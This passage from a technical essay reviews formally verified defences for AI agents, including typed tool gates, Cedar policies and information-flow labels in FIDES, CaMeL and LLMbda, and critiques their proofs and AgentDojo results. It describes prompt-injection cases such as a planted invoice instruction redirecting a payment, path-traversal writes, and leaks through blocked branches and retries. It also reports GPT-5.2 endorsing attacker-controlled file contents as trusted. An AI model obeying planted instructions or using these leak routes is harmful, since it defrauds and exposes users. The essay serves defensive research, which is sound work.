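Erik Meijer proposes such a design in "Guardians of the Agents" (2026). The model writes a workflow, and a verifier checks it against conditions that must hold before and after each step. A bank transfer, for example, might require an amount of at most 100 euros and a recipient from the user's address book. The verifier uses an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. If no values can violate the conditions, the workflow passes. Such conditions can be more exact than the types in ELBA's examples, which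 do not limit amounts. However, Odersky and colleagues object that somebody has to write the conditions separately from the program.

ACE, a design from the 2026 NDSS security conference, plans in two steps. The model first writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone, because the apps' descriptions could contain planted instructions. The system then matches each step of the plan to an installed app. ACE checks the finished plan against the user's rules about where data may go, and keeps the apps separate while the plan runs.

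A plan made in advance works well for the summarising skill, whose steps are always the same, but not for a request such as "read my landlord's email and deal with it", because the right steps depend on the email. In one comparison on AgentDojo with security policies switched on, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL, which plans in advance, but took about three times as long, mainly because it calls the model again after reading data.

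### Libraries, rejected programs and the compiler

None of these systems directly helps with the tens of thousands of existing skills, whose scripts are mostly Python or shell commands that a Haskell or Scala compiler cannot check. TACIT can start outside programs from a list of permitted commands, but it then guarantees only what that list ensures. If the list includes a command that prints files, generated code could use it to read a secret as plain text, unless a sandbox prevents this.

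The full guarantee requires rewriting the tools as typed libraries. Odersky and colleagues put the shared part of TACIT at about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the airline and retail libraries at a few hundred lines each. That is modest for a company with a dozen tools. But a wrong type in such a library, for example one that overlooks redirects, has the same consequences as a wrong entry in an analyser's table.

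How often the compiler rejects a program depends mostly on the model and the task. In ELBA's AgentDojo experiments, the model ran out of attempts in 7 of 2,688 runs. With TACIT on τ²-bench, between 0.3% and 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt. LACUNA's compiler rejected 22.4% of the programs that deepseek-v4-flash wrote for the retail tasks, and 89% of those that gemini-3.1-flash-lite wrote for a telephone company's customers. Rejections are safe, but each one requires another call to the model. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models write worse Scala than Python because they have seen less of it in training. If so, better training would help.

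The compiler is a large program that has not been proved correct. An attacker who can influence what the model writes may deliberately exploit a gap in the type system, just as they may exploit the features that a soundy analyser ignores. Xu and colleagues report that earlier attempts to extend Scala's capture checking had several soundness problems of this kind. The developers of both ELBA and TACIT therefore regard an operating-system sandbox as a useful addition, because it can still limit which files and hosts a program reaches if the type system fails.

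## Checking tool calls at a gate and combining the proofs

ELBA, TACIT and LACUNA check whole programs that a model has written. Most agents instead emit single tool calls, which contain no code to type-check and which the script analysis does not cover. When the model emits a call to write notes/news.md, the runtime therefore has to allow or block it.

Metere's Method B places this decision in a *gate*, the single point through which every tool call must pass before the runtime carries it out. It uses types to show that no call bypasses the gate. His Method C searches for runs in which the runtime's log and the actual effects disagree. A composition theorem combines both methods with the script analysis. The paper is a preprint, and Metere is a consultant who publishes enclawed, the framework it describes.

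### Types with conditions

A *refinement type* is an ordinary type with a logical condition attached. For example, {v : Int | 0 ≤ v ≤ 255} is the type of integers from 0 to 255. If a function takes this type, the type checker allows a call only if it can prove that the argument satisfies the condition.

The checker can use the conditions a program tests as evidence. *HMC* (2010), a paper on verifying functional programs, gives the example of an expression that the program evaluates only if x > 100. The type checker adds x > 100 to its assumptions while checking that expression. Ranjit Jhala and Niki Vazou's tutorial *Refinement Types* (2020) calls this path-sensitive reasoning. The abstract interpreter did the same when it used the host test in fetch.py to narrow the summary of the host.

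Metere gives the runtime's dispatch function, which carries out tool calls, a type of this form:

dispatch : {c : Call | cap(c) ∈ D} → Result

Here cap(c) is the capability that the call c needs. The code around dispatch could look like this:

```
1  call = parse(model_output)
2  if cap(call) in D:
3      dispatch(call)
4  else:
5      refuse(call)
```

The compiler checks these lines before the agent runs, so it cannot determine whether a future call will need a capability in D. It accepts the program because line 3 runs only after the test on line 2 has succeeded. If someone deletes the test, line 3 no longer type-checks.

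The run-time test therefore determines whether each call is allowed, and the static proof shows that every path to dispatch goes through the test. The proof is most useful as the runtime grows. If a developer adds a routine that stores failed calls and dispatches them again later without testing them, the compiler rejects the routine.

Metere blurs the roles of the types and the run-time test. The types cannot reject a call outside D at compile time, because the call is text that arrives after compilation. Metere nevertheless writes that such a call is a compile-time error, which the types exclude before the gate is consulted. He also gives bad advice when he tells developers to keep either the type or the run-time test, on the grounds that having both is redundant. The type check succeeds only because of the test, and without the test nothing examines the calls. A strict type checker would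 report an error if the test were removed. TypeScript, which Metere recommends as the simplest option, might not, because it lets a programmer assert that a value has a certain type and discards all types before the program runs.

The code that Metere ships does keep the test. It throws an error for any call outside D, and a separate routine runs the test on every capability in the vocabulary. That routine checks one function thoroughly, but it does not show that the rest of the runtime always uses that function.

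### Theorem 2 and its conditions

Theorem 2 states that if dispatch type-checks with the condition above, no call whose capability lies outside D can reach a host function through the runtime, whatever the model emits. (A host function is one that acts on the operating system or the network.)

The soundness of the type system ensures that every use of dispatch satisfies the condition. The proof also requires that the runtime can reach host functions only through dispatch, which the type of dispatch does not establish. For example, a plug-in that imports the file library and writes to the disk directly would pass the type check. Metere leaves this requirement to be checked by a one-time inspection or a separate analyser, but a single inspection is weak support for code that changes every week. An effect system could do better, because the compiler would reject any function outside dispatch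 that can write files.

The theorem also depends on cap identifying the right target. If a tool call would write to notes/../SKILL.md, cap has to resolve the path and report a write to SKILL.md. If it checks only the first few characters, it reports a write in notes and the gate accepts the call. Metere's formal definition of containment drops each capability's target and keeps only its name, so read literally, permission to write in notes would be permission to write anywhere. He presumably wants the gate to compare targets too, since his capabilities have hosts and paths as parameters.

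Theorem 2 also requires the gate to refuse every call outside D, even one that a person would approve. Metere's companion paper, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), describes how the gate treats skills at four levels of verification, called UNVERIFIED, DECLARED, TESTED and FORMAL. For an unverified skill, a person has to confirm every irreversible call, such as sending an email. From DECLARED upwards, where an authorised signer has vouched for the manifest, the runtime approves calls within D without asking. The paper gives two different rules for calls outside D. In one passage the gate always refuses them, and in another it passes them to a decision-maker called the broker, which may ask a person. If the person says yes, the runtime executes an effect outside D, and Theorem 2 no longer holds.

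### What a permitted call can still do

Suppose an agent pays invoices and D allows payments of up to €500. One invoice contains a planted instruction with a new account number, and the model issues a call to pay €480 to that account. D contains the capability the call needs, so the gate accepts the call and the money goes to the attacker. The payment capability in Metere's vocabulary lists a currency and an amount but no recipient, so a manifest that follows the vocabulary exactly could not prevent this.

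A stricter condition could require the recipient to be in the user's address book. Refinement types can express that condition, and a run-time test can check it. The model could still pay the wrong supplier in the address book, because the call does not show which supplier the user meant.

### The claimed limit on leakage

Metere also claims that the gate limits how much information a manipulated model can leak. He describes the gate as a function π that maps each call y to its capability if that capability is in D, and otherwise to ⊥, which here means "refused". The output has at most |D| + 1 possible values, so it carries at most

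log₂(|D| + 1) bits per call.

He supports this with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory according to which processing a message cannot add information about its source:

I(world; π(Y)) ≤ I(world; Y).

I(A; B) is the average number of bits that B reveals about A, and Y is the model's call. For a skill with three capabilities, the limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

The inequality is correct, but it applies only to π(Y), the name of the capability. The runtime must also pass on the arguments, or the tool could not work. If one argument is a text of 200 characters, each chosen freely from 64 symbols, then each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits and the text carries 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, which is 600 times the claimed limit. The web address that the model passes to fetch.py is an argument of this kind.

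A correct limit would depend on how many different calls, including their arguments, the gate permits. If it permits N, one call reveals at most log₂(N + 1) bits. A tool that accepts only 15 fixed addresses would therefore leak at most 4 bits per call. Metere mentions arguments only as a way to tighten his limit, although they are the reason it fails. Even a true limit of 2 bits per call would give little protection over a long session, because 64 calls could reveal a 128-bit encryption key.

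### Matching the log with the effects

After a run, the owner of the computer may want to know whether the runtime's log is true. Metere proposes a condition he calls the *biconditional*: the effects executed and the calls approved in the log must match one to one. Checking it means recording the state of a chosen set of objects, such as the files in a folder, before and after the run, and comparing the changes with the log entries for calls that the runtime approved and successfully executed. The comparison uses only the operation and its target.

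Suppose that the log contains one such entry, a write to notes/news.md. The comparison can then turn out as follows:

| Observed change | Result | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| notes/news.md | match | |
| notes/news.md and SKILL.md | change without an entry | something bypassed the gate |
| none | entry without a change | forged entry, or a write that failed silently |
| notes/old.md | both kinds of mismatch | the write went to the wrong file |

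The check does not examine content, so it passes if the model writes a false summary to the right file. It also does not detect reads, because reading changes nothing. If another program changes a file during the run, the check may attribute the change to the agent. It may also fail to detect an attacker's change to a file that the agent had permission to change. Metere lists all these limits himself.

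Taken literally, his definition would also make the check report a mismatch when the log is accurate. If the agent writes notes/news.md twice, the log has two entries, but comparing the folder before and after the run shows only one changed file.

Metere tested the check in 27,000 simulated runs. A fifth were clean, and each of the others contained one of four deliberate faults: a write that bypassed the gate, a forged entry, a silent failure or a write to the wrong target. The check found every fault and raised no false alarms. Some settings had 200 turns and only ten files, so some files must have been written more than once unless nearly all the turns were reads. The test program therefore probably counts changes differently from the definition. The perfect score shows that the code does what Metere intended, because the faults are exactly the mismatches the check was designed to find.

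A second experiment used 9,724 messages written by models from ten families, about half of them hostile. The open-source runtime, which adds a scanner for sensitive data to the check, stopped 76.3% of the hostile messages and none of the non-hostile ones. Metere explains that many of the missed messages were harmless, for example because the model had refused to write an attack. Metere also says the runtime caught every message that contained a real fault, but this is true almost by definition if a real fault means one that causes a mismatch.

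The check also comes late. At the TESTED and FORMAL levels, the runtime performs it between rounds. The runtime ends the session after a mismatch, but it cannot undo an email or a payment that has already been sent.

### Searching for a mismatch in advance

*Bounded model checking* searches all runs up to a fixed length for a violation of some property. Metere's Method C uses it to check that the log matches the effects. The method describes the gate, the log and the state of the world in logical formulas, lets the model emit any call at each step, and searches for a sequence of calls that leads to a mismatch. If such a sequence exists, the search returns it. Otherwise, by Theorem 3, no session up to that length has a mismatch.

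Metere reduces each call to one of |D| + 1 symbols, one for each declared capability and one for everything else. There are (|D| + 1)^K sequences of K calls. For ten capabilities and eight calls this is 11⁸, the roughly 210 million sequences mentioned earlier, which a computer can go through one by one. His worked example has three capabilities and 100 calls, which gives

4¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰.

At a billion sequences per second, checking them all would take about 5 × 10⁴³ years. The default version of Method C checks sequences one by one, so it could not have produced the result in the example. With four symbols, 210 million sequences cover only 13 calls. A problem of this size needs an SMT solver such as Z3, which can rule out huge sets of sequences in one logical step. Metere reports that Z3 found no violation in the example and that this layer took a few seconds per skill.

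A gate this simple, though, doesn't need a bounded search. Suppose that the log and the effects match so far, and consider the next call. If it is outside D, the gate refuses it, so nothing changes and the log gains no entry for an executed call. If it is inside D, the runtime executes it and adds one entry. The log and the effects still match in both cases, so by induction they match for sessions of any length. A bounded search is more useful when the gate's decision depends on earlier calls, for instance when a skill may spend at most €1,000 in total.

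Both arguments apply to a model of the runtime in which executing a call always adds the right log entry. They don't rule out the actual runtime writing to the wrong file or losing an entry after a crash. The default search does not seem to examine the skill either. The hash that identifies each search problem covers only D and the maximum length, so two skills with the same manifest produce the same search problem, whatever their scripts contain.

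For longer sessions, Metere relies on comparing the log with the effects while the agent runs. The runtime buffers reversible changes, typically for about 100 calls, and makes the comparison whenever it empties the buffer.

### The composition theorem

Theorem 4 combines the three methods to show that the skill has containment in every session if every script passes Method A, the gate passes Method B, the search in Method C finds no mismatch, and the runtime compares the log with the effects every time it empties the buffer.

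The theorem is false under Metere's definition of containment, because that definition also counts calls that the gate refused, and no gate can stop the model from emitting them. The error in the proof is the step from "no call outside D reaches a host function" to "no call outside D appears in the trace".

The argument does work for executed effects. Let X(τ) be the set of effects that the computer executed in a run with trace τ. The repaired theorem needs these conditions:

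1. The model's output can cause an effect only by way of the gate.
2. The gate carries out a call only if its capability and target are in D, and nobody can override a refusal.
3. Every built-in tool has only the effects that cap reports for it.
4. For every script p that the gate can start, the analysis is sound and Ê(p) ⊆ D.
5. The operating system, the libraries and the network behave as the analysis assumes.

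Then X(τ) ⊆ D for every run, whatever the model emits.

To prove it, take any executed effect. By condition 1, it came from a call that the gate accepted. If the call used a built-in tool, the effect is in D by conditions 2 and 3. If the call started a script, the effect is in D by condition 4. Condition 5 ensures that the effects on the computer are the ones in the analysis.

Metere's proof does not mention condition 3. It divides effects into those of the skill's scripts and those of the model's calls, but a tool that belongs to the runtime has its own effects. His vocabulary includes a capability to use a tool with a given name. For example, if D lists a search tool by name and that tool contacts arbitrary hosts, the gate accepts the call and the script analysis does not cover the tool's code.

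The repaired proof does not use Method C or the comparison with the log. Metere's own proof also derives containment from Methods A and B alone. Method C and the log comparison are about whether the record of a run is accurate, which matters after an incident but does not limit what the agent can do.

If several skills are active in one session, the theorem bounds the effects only by the union of their declared sets. The same model could therefore read a private file through one skill and send its contents in a message through another, with each call staying within its own skill's manifest. Metere claims that two skills cannot cooperate to leak data because neither gains the other's permissions, but this leak doesn't require either skill to gain them.

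### What Metere leaves outside the guarantee

Metere names three kinds of behaviour that the combined methods do not cover:

- The model may reveal sensitive information in an ordinary message to the user, which needs no capability. He relies on a separate scanner for this.
- The world may change between the approval of a call and its execution, for example because someone has deleted the file in the meantime.
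- Someone may pressure or trick the operator into approving a call that he or she should have refused.

This list does not agree with the paper's abstract, which names the model's freedom to refuse as the only residual.

Contrary to another of Metere's claims, a change between approval and execution can violate containment, because the gate's path check leaves the same gap for symbolic links as ELBA's. The runtime can prevent this by opening the folder first and then working only with the opened folder, but the proof would have to cover that code too.

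### Evidence that travels with the skill

Metere wants each verified skill to carry its evidence, an idea based on the *proof-carrying code* that George Necula introduced in 1997. The producer of a program supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the user's computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even though finding one can be difficult, so the user has to trust only a small checker and not the producer or the producer's tools.

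The bundle for a skill has four files:

| File | Contents | What the runtime does when it starts |
|---|---|---|
| static.json | the estimated effects of each script | repeats Method A and compares the results |
| types.proof | a record that the gate type-checks with this D | repeats the type check |
| smt.unsat | the search problem and the result that no mismatch exists | repeats the search |
| manifest.attest.json | hashes of the other files and the versions of the tools, with a signature | checks the signature and the signer's authority |

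Metere says this is precisely the structure of proof-carrying code, but the script analysis resembles it only weakly. The file static.json contains a result but no proof, so the runtime has to rerun the whole analyser, which will miss whatever it missed the first time. In Necula's design, a faulty tool on the producer's side would generate a faulty proof, and the checker would reject it. The search is closer to proof-carrying code when the solver supplies a certificate that an independent program can check.

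The trusted base of Metere's system includes the analyser and its table of library functions, the type checker, the search program, the function cap, the code that checks signatures, the signers, and the runtime. He records the exact versions of the tools so that an operator can audit them once or replace them with verified ones. An audit is realistic because the bundle verifier is about 350 lines of JavaScript and the default system needs no outside solver.

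His rule for failed checks is too lenient. If the new analysis of a script differs from the stored one, the runtime refuses to load the skill. After other failures, it only lowers the skill to DECLARED. According to the companion paper, the gate at that level still allows irreversible calls within D without anyone's approval. A skill with an invalid proof would keep the main privilege that the proof was supposed to justify. Lowering the skill to UNVERIFIED would be safer.

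### Cedar, a policy language with machine-checked proofs

Metere assumes that his gate works correctly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has gone further with Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what. An application sends each request to Cedar's authorisation engine, which evaluates the rules and allows or denies the request. Each rule either permits or forbids, and the engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does.

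Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues describe the development process in *How We Built Cedar* (2024). They wrote a model of the engine in Lean and proved, among other things, that a forbid rule always wins, that the engine denies any request that no rule permits, that rule order makes no difference, and that evaluation always ends. Customers use a separate engine written in Rust, which the team compares with the Lean model on millions of random inputs every day. The team found four bugs in the validator, the component that checks rules for type errors, while writing the proofs, and another 21 in various components through testing.

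Cedar's proofs are about its Lean model, so Metere's description of the evaluator as formally verified is strictly true only of the model. In 2024 the model had about 1,700 lines, compared with 15,700 for the Rust code, and tests on random inputs check that the two agree. This combination of proofs and tests is weaker than a proof about the Rust code but much stronger than ordinary testing, because the model gives the correct answer for every random input. According to Lean's developers, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, the proofs and the tests are up to date.

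The validator matters for safety because Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance by reading a field that the request does not have. Ignoring a permit rule is cautious, but ignoring a forbid rule may allow a request that should have been blocked. The Lean proofs show that a rule the validator has accepted never causes a type error, as long as the requests have the expected form.

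### Cedar as a gate for agents

On 3 March 2026, AWS made Cedar rules generally available for agents built on its Amazon Bedrock AgentCore platform. A gateway outside the agent's code intercepts each tool call and carries it out only if the rules allow it. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS justifies this design by assuming, as Metere does, that the model must be treated as untrusted.

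Cedar rules can test a call's arguments as well as its name. AgentCore turns each tool into a Cedar action and makes the tool's parameters available to the rules, as AWS explains in *Schema constraints*. A simplified rule for the summarising skill could read:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"write_file", resource)
when { context.input.path like "notes/*" };
```

This rule has the same hole as the first version of fetch.py, since the star matches any text and the path notes/../SKILL.md therefore passes. Cedar has no regular expressions and does not resolve paths, but a second rule can close the hole:

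```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"write_file", resource)
when { context.input.path like "*..*" };
```

The proofs about the engine guarantee that the forbid rule takes precedence if it is present, but they could not have revealed that it was missing. The documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a harmless example of a mistake in a policy. The rule is meant to limit refunds to $500 or less, but as written it requires an amount below 500, so a refund of exactly $500 fails.

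Cedar's designers made the language simple enough for an SMT solver to compare rules. If someone wrote a second version of the refund rule with "at most 500" and asked whether the two were equivalent, the solver would return a refund of exactly $500 as a request on which they differ. Emina Torlak's *SymCert* (2026) proves in Lean that five such analyses are correct if the solver is. They determine whether a set of rules denies everything, allows everything, allows at least as much as another set, is equivalent to another set, or allows none of the requests that another set allows. A tool built on these analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight sample applications. AWS runs a Rust version in production and tests it daily against the Lean version.

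AWS also offers a language model that translates rules from plain English. Automatic checks then reject a translation that can never apply or always applies. They would not reject the refund rule, because "less than 500" is true of some refunds but not all.

Cedar and Metere's gate both check calls only when they arrive, although Metere cites this as one respect in which Cedar is weaker than his system. His system differs in that it also analyses the scripts that a permitted call can start. The two would work well together, with Cedar's engine as the gate and a sound analysis for the scripts, but Condition 1 of the repaired theorem would still need its own proof. AgentCore applies the rules only to calls that go through the gateway, so an agent that can also open network connections directly could avoid them.

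AWS has since extended the rules to conditions that, according to its documentation, depend on earlier events in the session, such as an approval before a transfer or a running total that must stay under a budget. Bounded model checking would suit these conditions better than it suits Metere's gate. Since June 2026, a rule can also use results from Guardrails, a service that can score how much a text looks like an attack (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Such a score is an estimate. If it appears only in forbid rules, a wrong score can block a harmless call or fail to block a harmful one, but it cannot permit anything that the other rules deny.

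An operator can also set a rule to LOG_ONLY mode. According to AWS, the engine then evaluates the rule and reports the result but does not enforce it. This is useful for trying out a rule, but a containment proof may rely only on active rules.

None of these rules can check where an argument came from. In the invoice example, a Cedar rule can test whether the account number is on a list, but the result is the same whether the model took the number from the user's request or from the planted instruction.

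## Tracking where information flows

Containment does not stop a model from reading a private file through one skill and sending its contents through another, and a gate cannot determine whether the account number in the invoice example came from the user or from the invoice. In both cases, the runtime would have to track where the data came from. *Information-flow control* does this by attaching a label to each piece of data and combining the labels whenever a program combines the data.

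### Labels

Dorothy Denning proposed in 1976 that such labels should form a lattice, like the summaries of effects. For confidentiality, two labels are often enough:

public ⊑ secret.

Here ⊑ means "may flow to". Public data may flow to a place meant for secrets, but secrets may not flow to a public place. Data computed from several inputs gets the join of their labels, so a text that draws on a public web page and a secret contract is secret.

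Integrity labels record whether an outsider could have influenced the data. Their order is

trusted ⊑ untrusted,

because the danger lies in untrusted data reaching a place that requires trusted data, such as the account number of a payment. With both kinds of label there are four combinations, from trusted and public at the bottom to untrusted and secret at the top.

Real agents need finer labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent design from Microsoft in which a confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. The join of two such labels is their intersection. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

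FIDES builds its policies from two rules. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to act and all the arguments are trusted. It allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the contents. The first rule stops the fraudulent payment in the invoice example because the account number came from an untrusted email, but it would also stop the payment if the invoice were honest.

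### Comparing two runs

Correct labels should ensure noninterference, meaning that changing the secret inputs does not change what a public observer receives. The table shows what three small programs post publicly when a secret salary changes.

| Program | Salary 3,000 | Salary 9,000 |
|---|---|---|
| post("report ready") | report ready | report ready |
| post(salary) | 3000 | 9000 |
| post(salary > 5000) | false | true |

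Only the program in the top row satisfies noninterference. The program in the bottom row violates it without ever posting the salary, so a scanner that searched outgoing messages for the number would find nothing.

No single run can reveal the violation, because a program that always posts "false" would produce the same message. A gate that checks each call against D therefore cannot enforce noninterference. Labels record what a message depends on, so they can enforce it if the runtime assigns and combines them correctly.

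The definition also works for integrity, where one changes the untrusted inputs and observes the trusted actions. An agent that makes payments has integrity in this sense if no change to the text of a web page can change any payment.

### A leak through a branch that does not run

Combining labels correctly is harder than it looks. In the following program, x and y start out public:

```
1  x = true
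2  y = true
3  if secret: x = false
4  if x: y = false
5  send(y)
```

Suppose that a monitor marks a variable as secret whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret.

| Line | If secret is true | If secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | x becomes false and secret | skipped, so x stays true and public |
| 4 | skipped, so y stays true and public | y becomes false and stays public |
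| 5 | sends true | sends false |

The program sends the exact value of the secret, and in both runs the monitor treats the message as public. When the secret is true, y depends on it because line 4 did *not* run. The monitor tracks only assignments that run, so it does not change the label of y. J. S. Fenton described a leak of this kind in 1974.

An analyser could avoid the leak by examining both branches in advance and raising the label of every variable that either might change. This is difficult when a branch runs code that the model has not written yet. Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan introduced a simpler rule for monitors that forbids a program to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. Under this rule, the monitor stops the program at line 3 if the secret is true.

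### What a blocked run reveals

Under this rule, the program sends "false" if the secret is false and sends nothing if it is true. An outsider who expects a message and gets none can infer that the secret is true. *Termination-insensitive* noninterference permits this leak because it compares only the results of runs that finish. Most practical systems guarantee only this property, since a stricter guarantee would require showing that no secret can influence whether a program finishes.

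A single run that reports only its final result reveals at most one bit this way, but many agents retry after a failure. If the runtime restarts a blocked program, and the program tests a different bit of an encryption key on each attempt, an outsider who can tell which attempts failed learns a 128-bit key after 128 attempts.

Garby and colleagues found both weaknesses in CaMeL, a 2025 defence in which a model writes a program and a special interpreter runs it and tracks labels. The interpreter raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs. An ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter repeats failed attempts, and each attempt starts with clean labels. CaMeL's developers knew about the loop and censored the error messages that pass through it, but the censored messages still reveal that an attempt failed.

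These leaks occur only in programs with an unusual form. CaMeL's model writes its program before it reads any outside data, so an attacker cannot simply request such a program through a web page. The leaks matter more for a proof, which must cover every program the model might write.

### Labelled conversations

LLMbda, the small language that Garby and colleagues designed for such proofs, labels the conversation with the model as well as every value. Sending a prompt raises the conversation's label to cover the prompt. The model's response gets the conversation's label, and if the response is code, everything the code computes gets at least that label. This is cautious, but nobody has to work out which part of a prompt influenced the response.

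Under these rules, once an agent working in a single conversation has read a web page, all the model's later responses are untrusted and the agent can no longer make a payment. LLMbda prevents this with two operations. The expression `fork e` runs `e` with a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original, and `clear` empties the current conversation.

With both, an agent can show an email to the model in a separate, empty conversation. The model's answer is untrusted, but neither the email nor the answer enters the main conversation, so the model's next response there is still trusted. The agent can store the answer or pass it to a tool that accepts untrusted text.

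In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the *dual-LLM pattern*, in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but cannot call tools. CaMeL and FIDES have the pattern built in, while an LLMbda programmer can choose where to use it.

The conversation is also the only thing that an LLMbda program can change in place, so the branch leak could occur only there. In one of the paper's examples, the program tells the model that x is false, then tells it inside a secret branch that x is true, and finally asks for x. The interpreter stops the program at the second message, in line with Austin and Flanagan's rule.

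### The noninterference theorem

Because a model samples its responses, the theorem for LLMbda has to compare probabilities. Take two starting points that differ only in data the observer may not see. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the program finishes with a result that looks like q to the observer. The theorem states that some distribution ω, with a total of at most 1, satisfies

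μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q.

The smallest candidate for ω takes the larger of the two probabilities for each q, so the condition amounts to

Σ max(μ₀(q), μ₁(q)) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all q.

Suppose a program asks the model to flip a fair coin and reports the outcome. When the secret is 0, the program reports heads and tails with probability 0.5 each. The table shows two ways it might behave when the secret is 1.

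| Behaviour when the secret is 1 | Heads | Tails | No result | Sum of the larger values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets stuck on tails | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Reports a biased coin | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 |

The theorem allows the program that gets stuck, which reveals the secret only by failing to finish, but rules out the biased coin. If a program always finishes, both distributions add up to 1, so the condition forces them to be equal.

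Garby and colleagues first tried a definition that compared probabilities only among the runs that finish. That definition would have rejected the program that gets stuck, because all its finished runs report heads when the secret is 1. They also prove a bound on how far the visible results can differ:

½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2,

where d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that the program does not finish. For the program that gets stuck, both sides are 0.25. A run that a label check blocks counts as unfinished, so the bound is weak for an agent that often runs into its own policies.

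The proof constructs ω by running the program under modified rules. Whenever a computation depends on data the observer is not allowed to see, the modified rules skip it and return an empty value. A skipped computation cannot get stuck, so each visible result is at least as likely as before. The hidden data also no longer affects the outcome, so both starting points give the same ω.

Lean has checked the whole argument. The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including programs that run code written by the model, and holds however the model's responses parse. The earlier result about the interpreter extends the theorem to the program that calls the model. Garby and colleagues believe that no other agent software has machine-checked security theorems about the code that runs. Developers still have to label the data sources correctly and put a label check in front of every sensitive tool,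 because the theorem guarantees only that labels do not understate what a value depends on.

### Endorsement

Strict integrity labels rule out some harmless actions. Suppose an agent has to reply to an email and put the email's category in the subject line, but the sending tool accepts only trusted text. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the category "general". The tool rejects this answer because it came from untrusted text.

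LLMbda's `endorse` operation relabels such a value as trusted. In this example, the program first checks that the answer is one of a few fixed tags. With eight tags, the sender of the email can choose among eight subjects, which is log₂ 8 = 3 bits of influence, but cannot write the subject. The same formula failed for Metere's gate because it also let through free text in the arguments.

Endorsement leaves the confidentiality label unchanged. If it removed that label along with the integrity label, a program could use it to leak secrets. Garby and colleagues prove that the noninterference theorem for secrets still holds whatever a program endorses and whatever an attacker puts into the untrusted inputs. The integrity of endorsed data is no longer guaranteed, so whether an endorsement is safe depends on the program's own checks.

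### What CaMeL and FIDES guarantee

Because CaMeL's model writes the program in advance, outside data can affect the program's values and which branches it takes, but not its text. CaMeL has no theorem comparable to LLMbda's, and its developers described a formal treatment as a "crucial direction" for further work. Besides the leaks through branches and retries, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into fixed text. This may be the most serious flaw in practice, because ordinary programs routinely build text this way.

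In FIDES, the planning model chooses one tool call at a time and can react to what it has learned. FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the planning model only their names. If the user wants three emails summarised and the summary sent to a colleague, the planning model calls a tool to fetch the emails, asks a quarantined model to summarise the variable that holds them, and sends the variable that holds the summary. The decision to send the message is trusted, but the text of the message is not. A planted instruction could therefore spoil the summary but not change the recipient. If the planning model has to see the emails itself, it can open the variable, but its later decisions then count as untrusted.

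The theorem for FIDES concerns *explicit secrecy*, which is weaker than noninterference. Explicit secrecy considers each path through a program separately and requires that the operations on that path do not carry secret data into public places. For example, a program might post "high" if a secret salary is above 5,000 and "low" otherwise. Each path posts a fixed word, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy, although anyone who reads the word learns whether the salary is above 5,000. The proof also treats the model as a deterministic function.

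Costa and colleagues deliberately chose the weaker property, arguing that full noninterference would in effect forbid every public action after the agent has read a secret. That is true of an agent that keeps everything it reads in one conversation. LLMbda avoids this restriction by letting an agent read a secret in a fork and still act publicly afterwards.

FIDES also assumes that the planning model is trustworthy as long as it has read only trusted data. If the model misunderstands the user and pays the wrong person, the payment still passes the integrity check. Metere's containment argument and LLMbda's theorem do not rely on this assumption.

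Costa and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AgentDojo with the attack that had worked best against that model. The attack succeeded 152 times against a basic agent, 21 times against FIDES without its policy checks, and never against FIDES with them. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
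| Basic agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With policies on, FIDES scores 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent on average, but still about 34 points lower than the unprotected agent. Part of the gap arises because GPT-4o often confused the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better.

### Two successful attacks in 1,296 runs

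Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The model writes a program for the user's request and tries it on artificial data until it works. Randori runs the program on the simulated bank account only after these practice runs succeed. Error messages from the practice runs contain no secrets or text from an attacker, so repeated attempts do not create the leak found in CaMeL.

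The benchmark combines 16 tasks with nine attacks. Three models attempted each of the 144 combinations three times, for a total of 1,296 runs, and the attack succeeded in only two. In 97 combinations, the program for the user's task would never contain the tool call that the attacker needs, so writing the program before reading any data is enough to defeat the attack. The other 47 combinations test the labels. They account for 423 runs, including both in which the attack succeeded.

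Both failures occurred with GPT-5.2 on the same combination of user task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent request. File contents are untrusted and the payment tool accepts only trusted arguments, so the model wrote a program that endorsed the contents as trusted.

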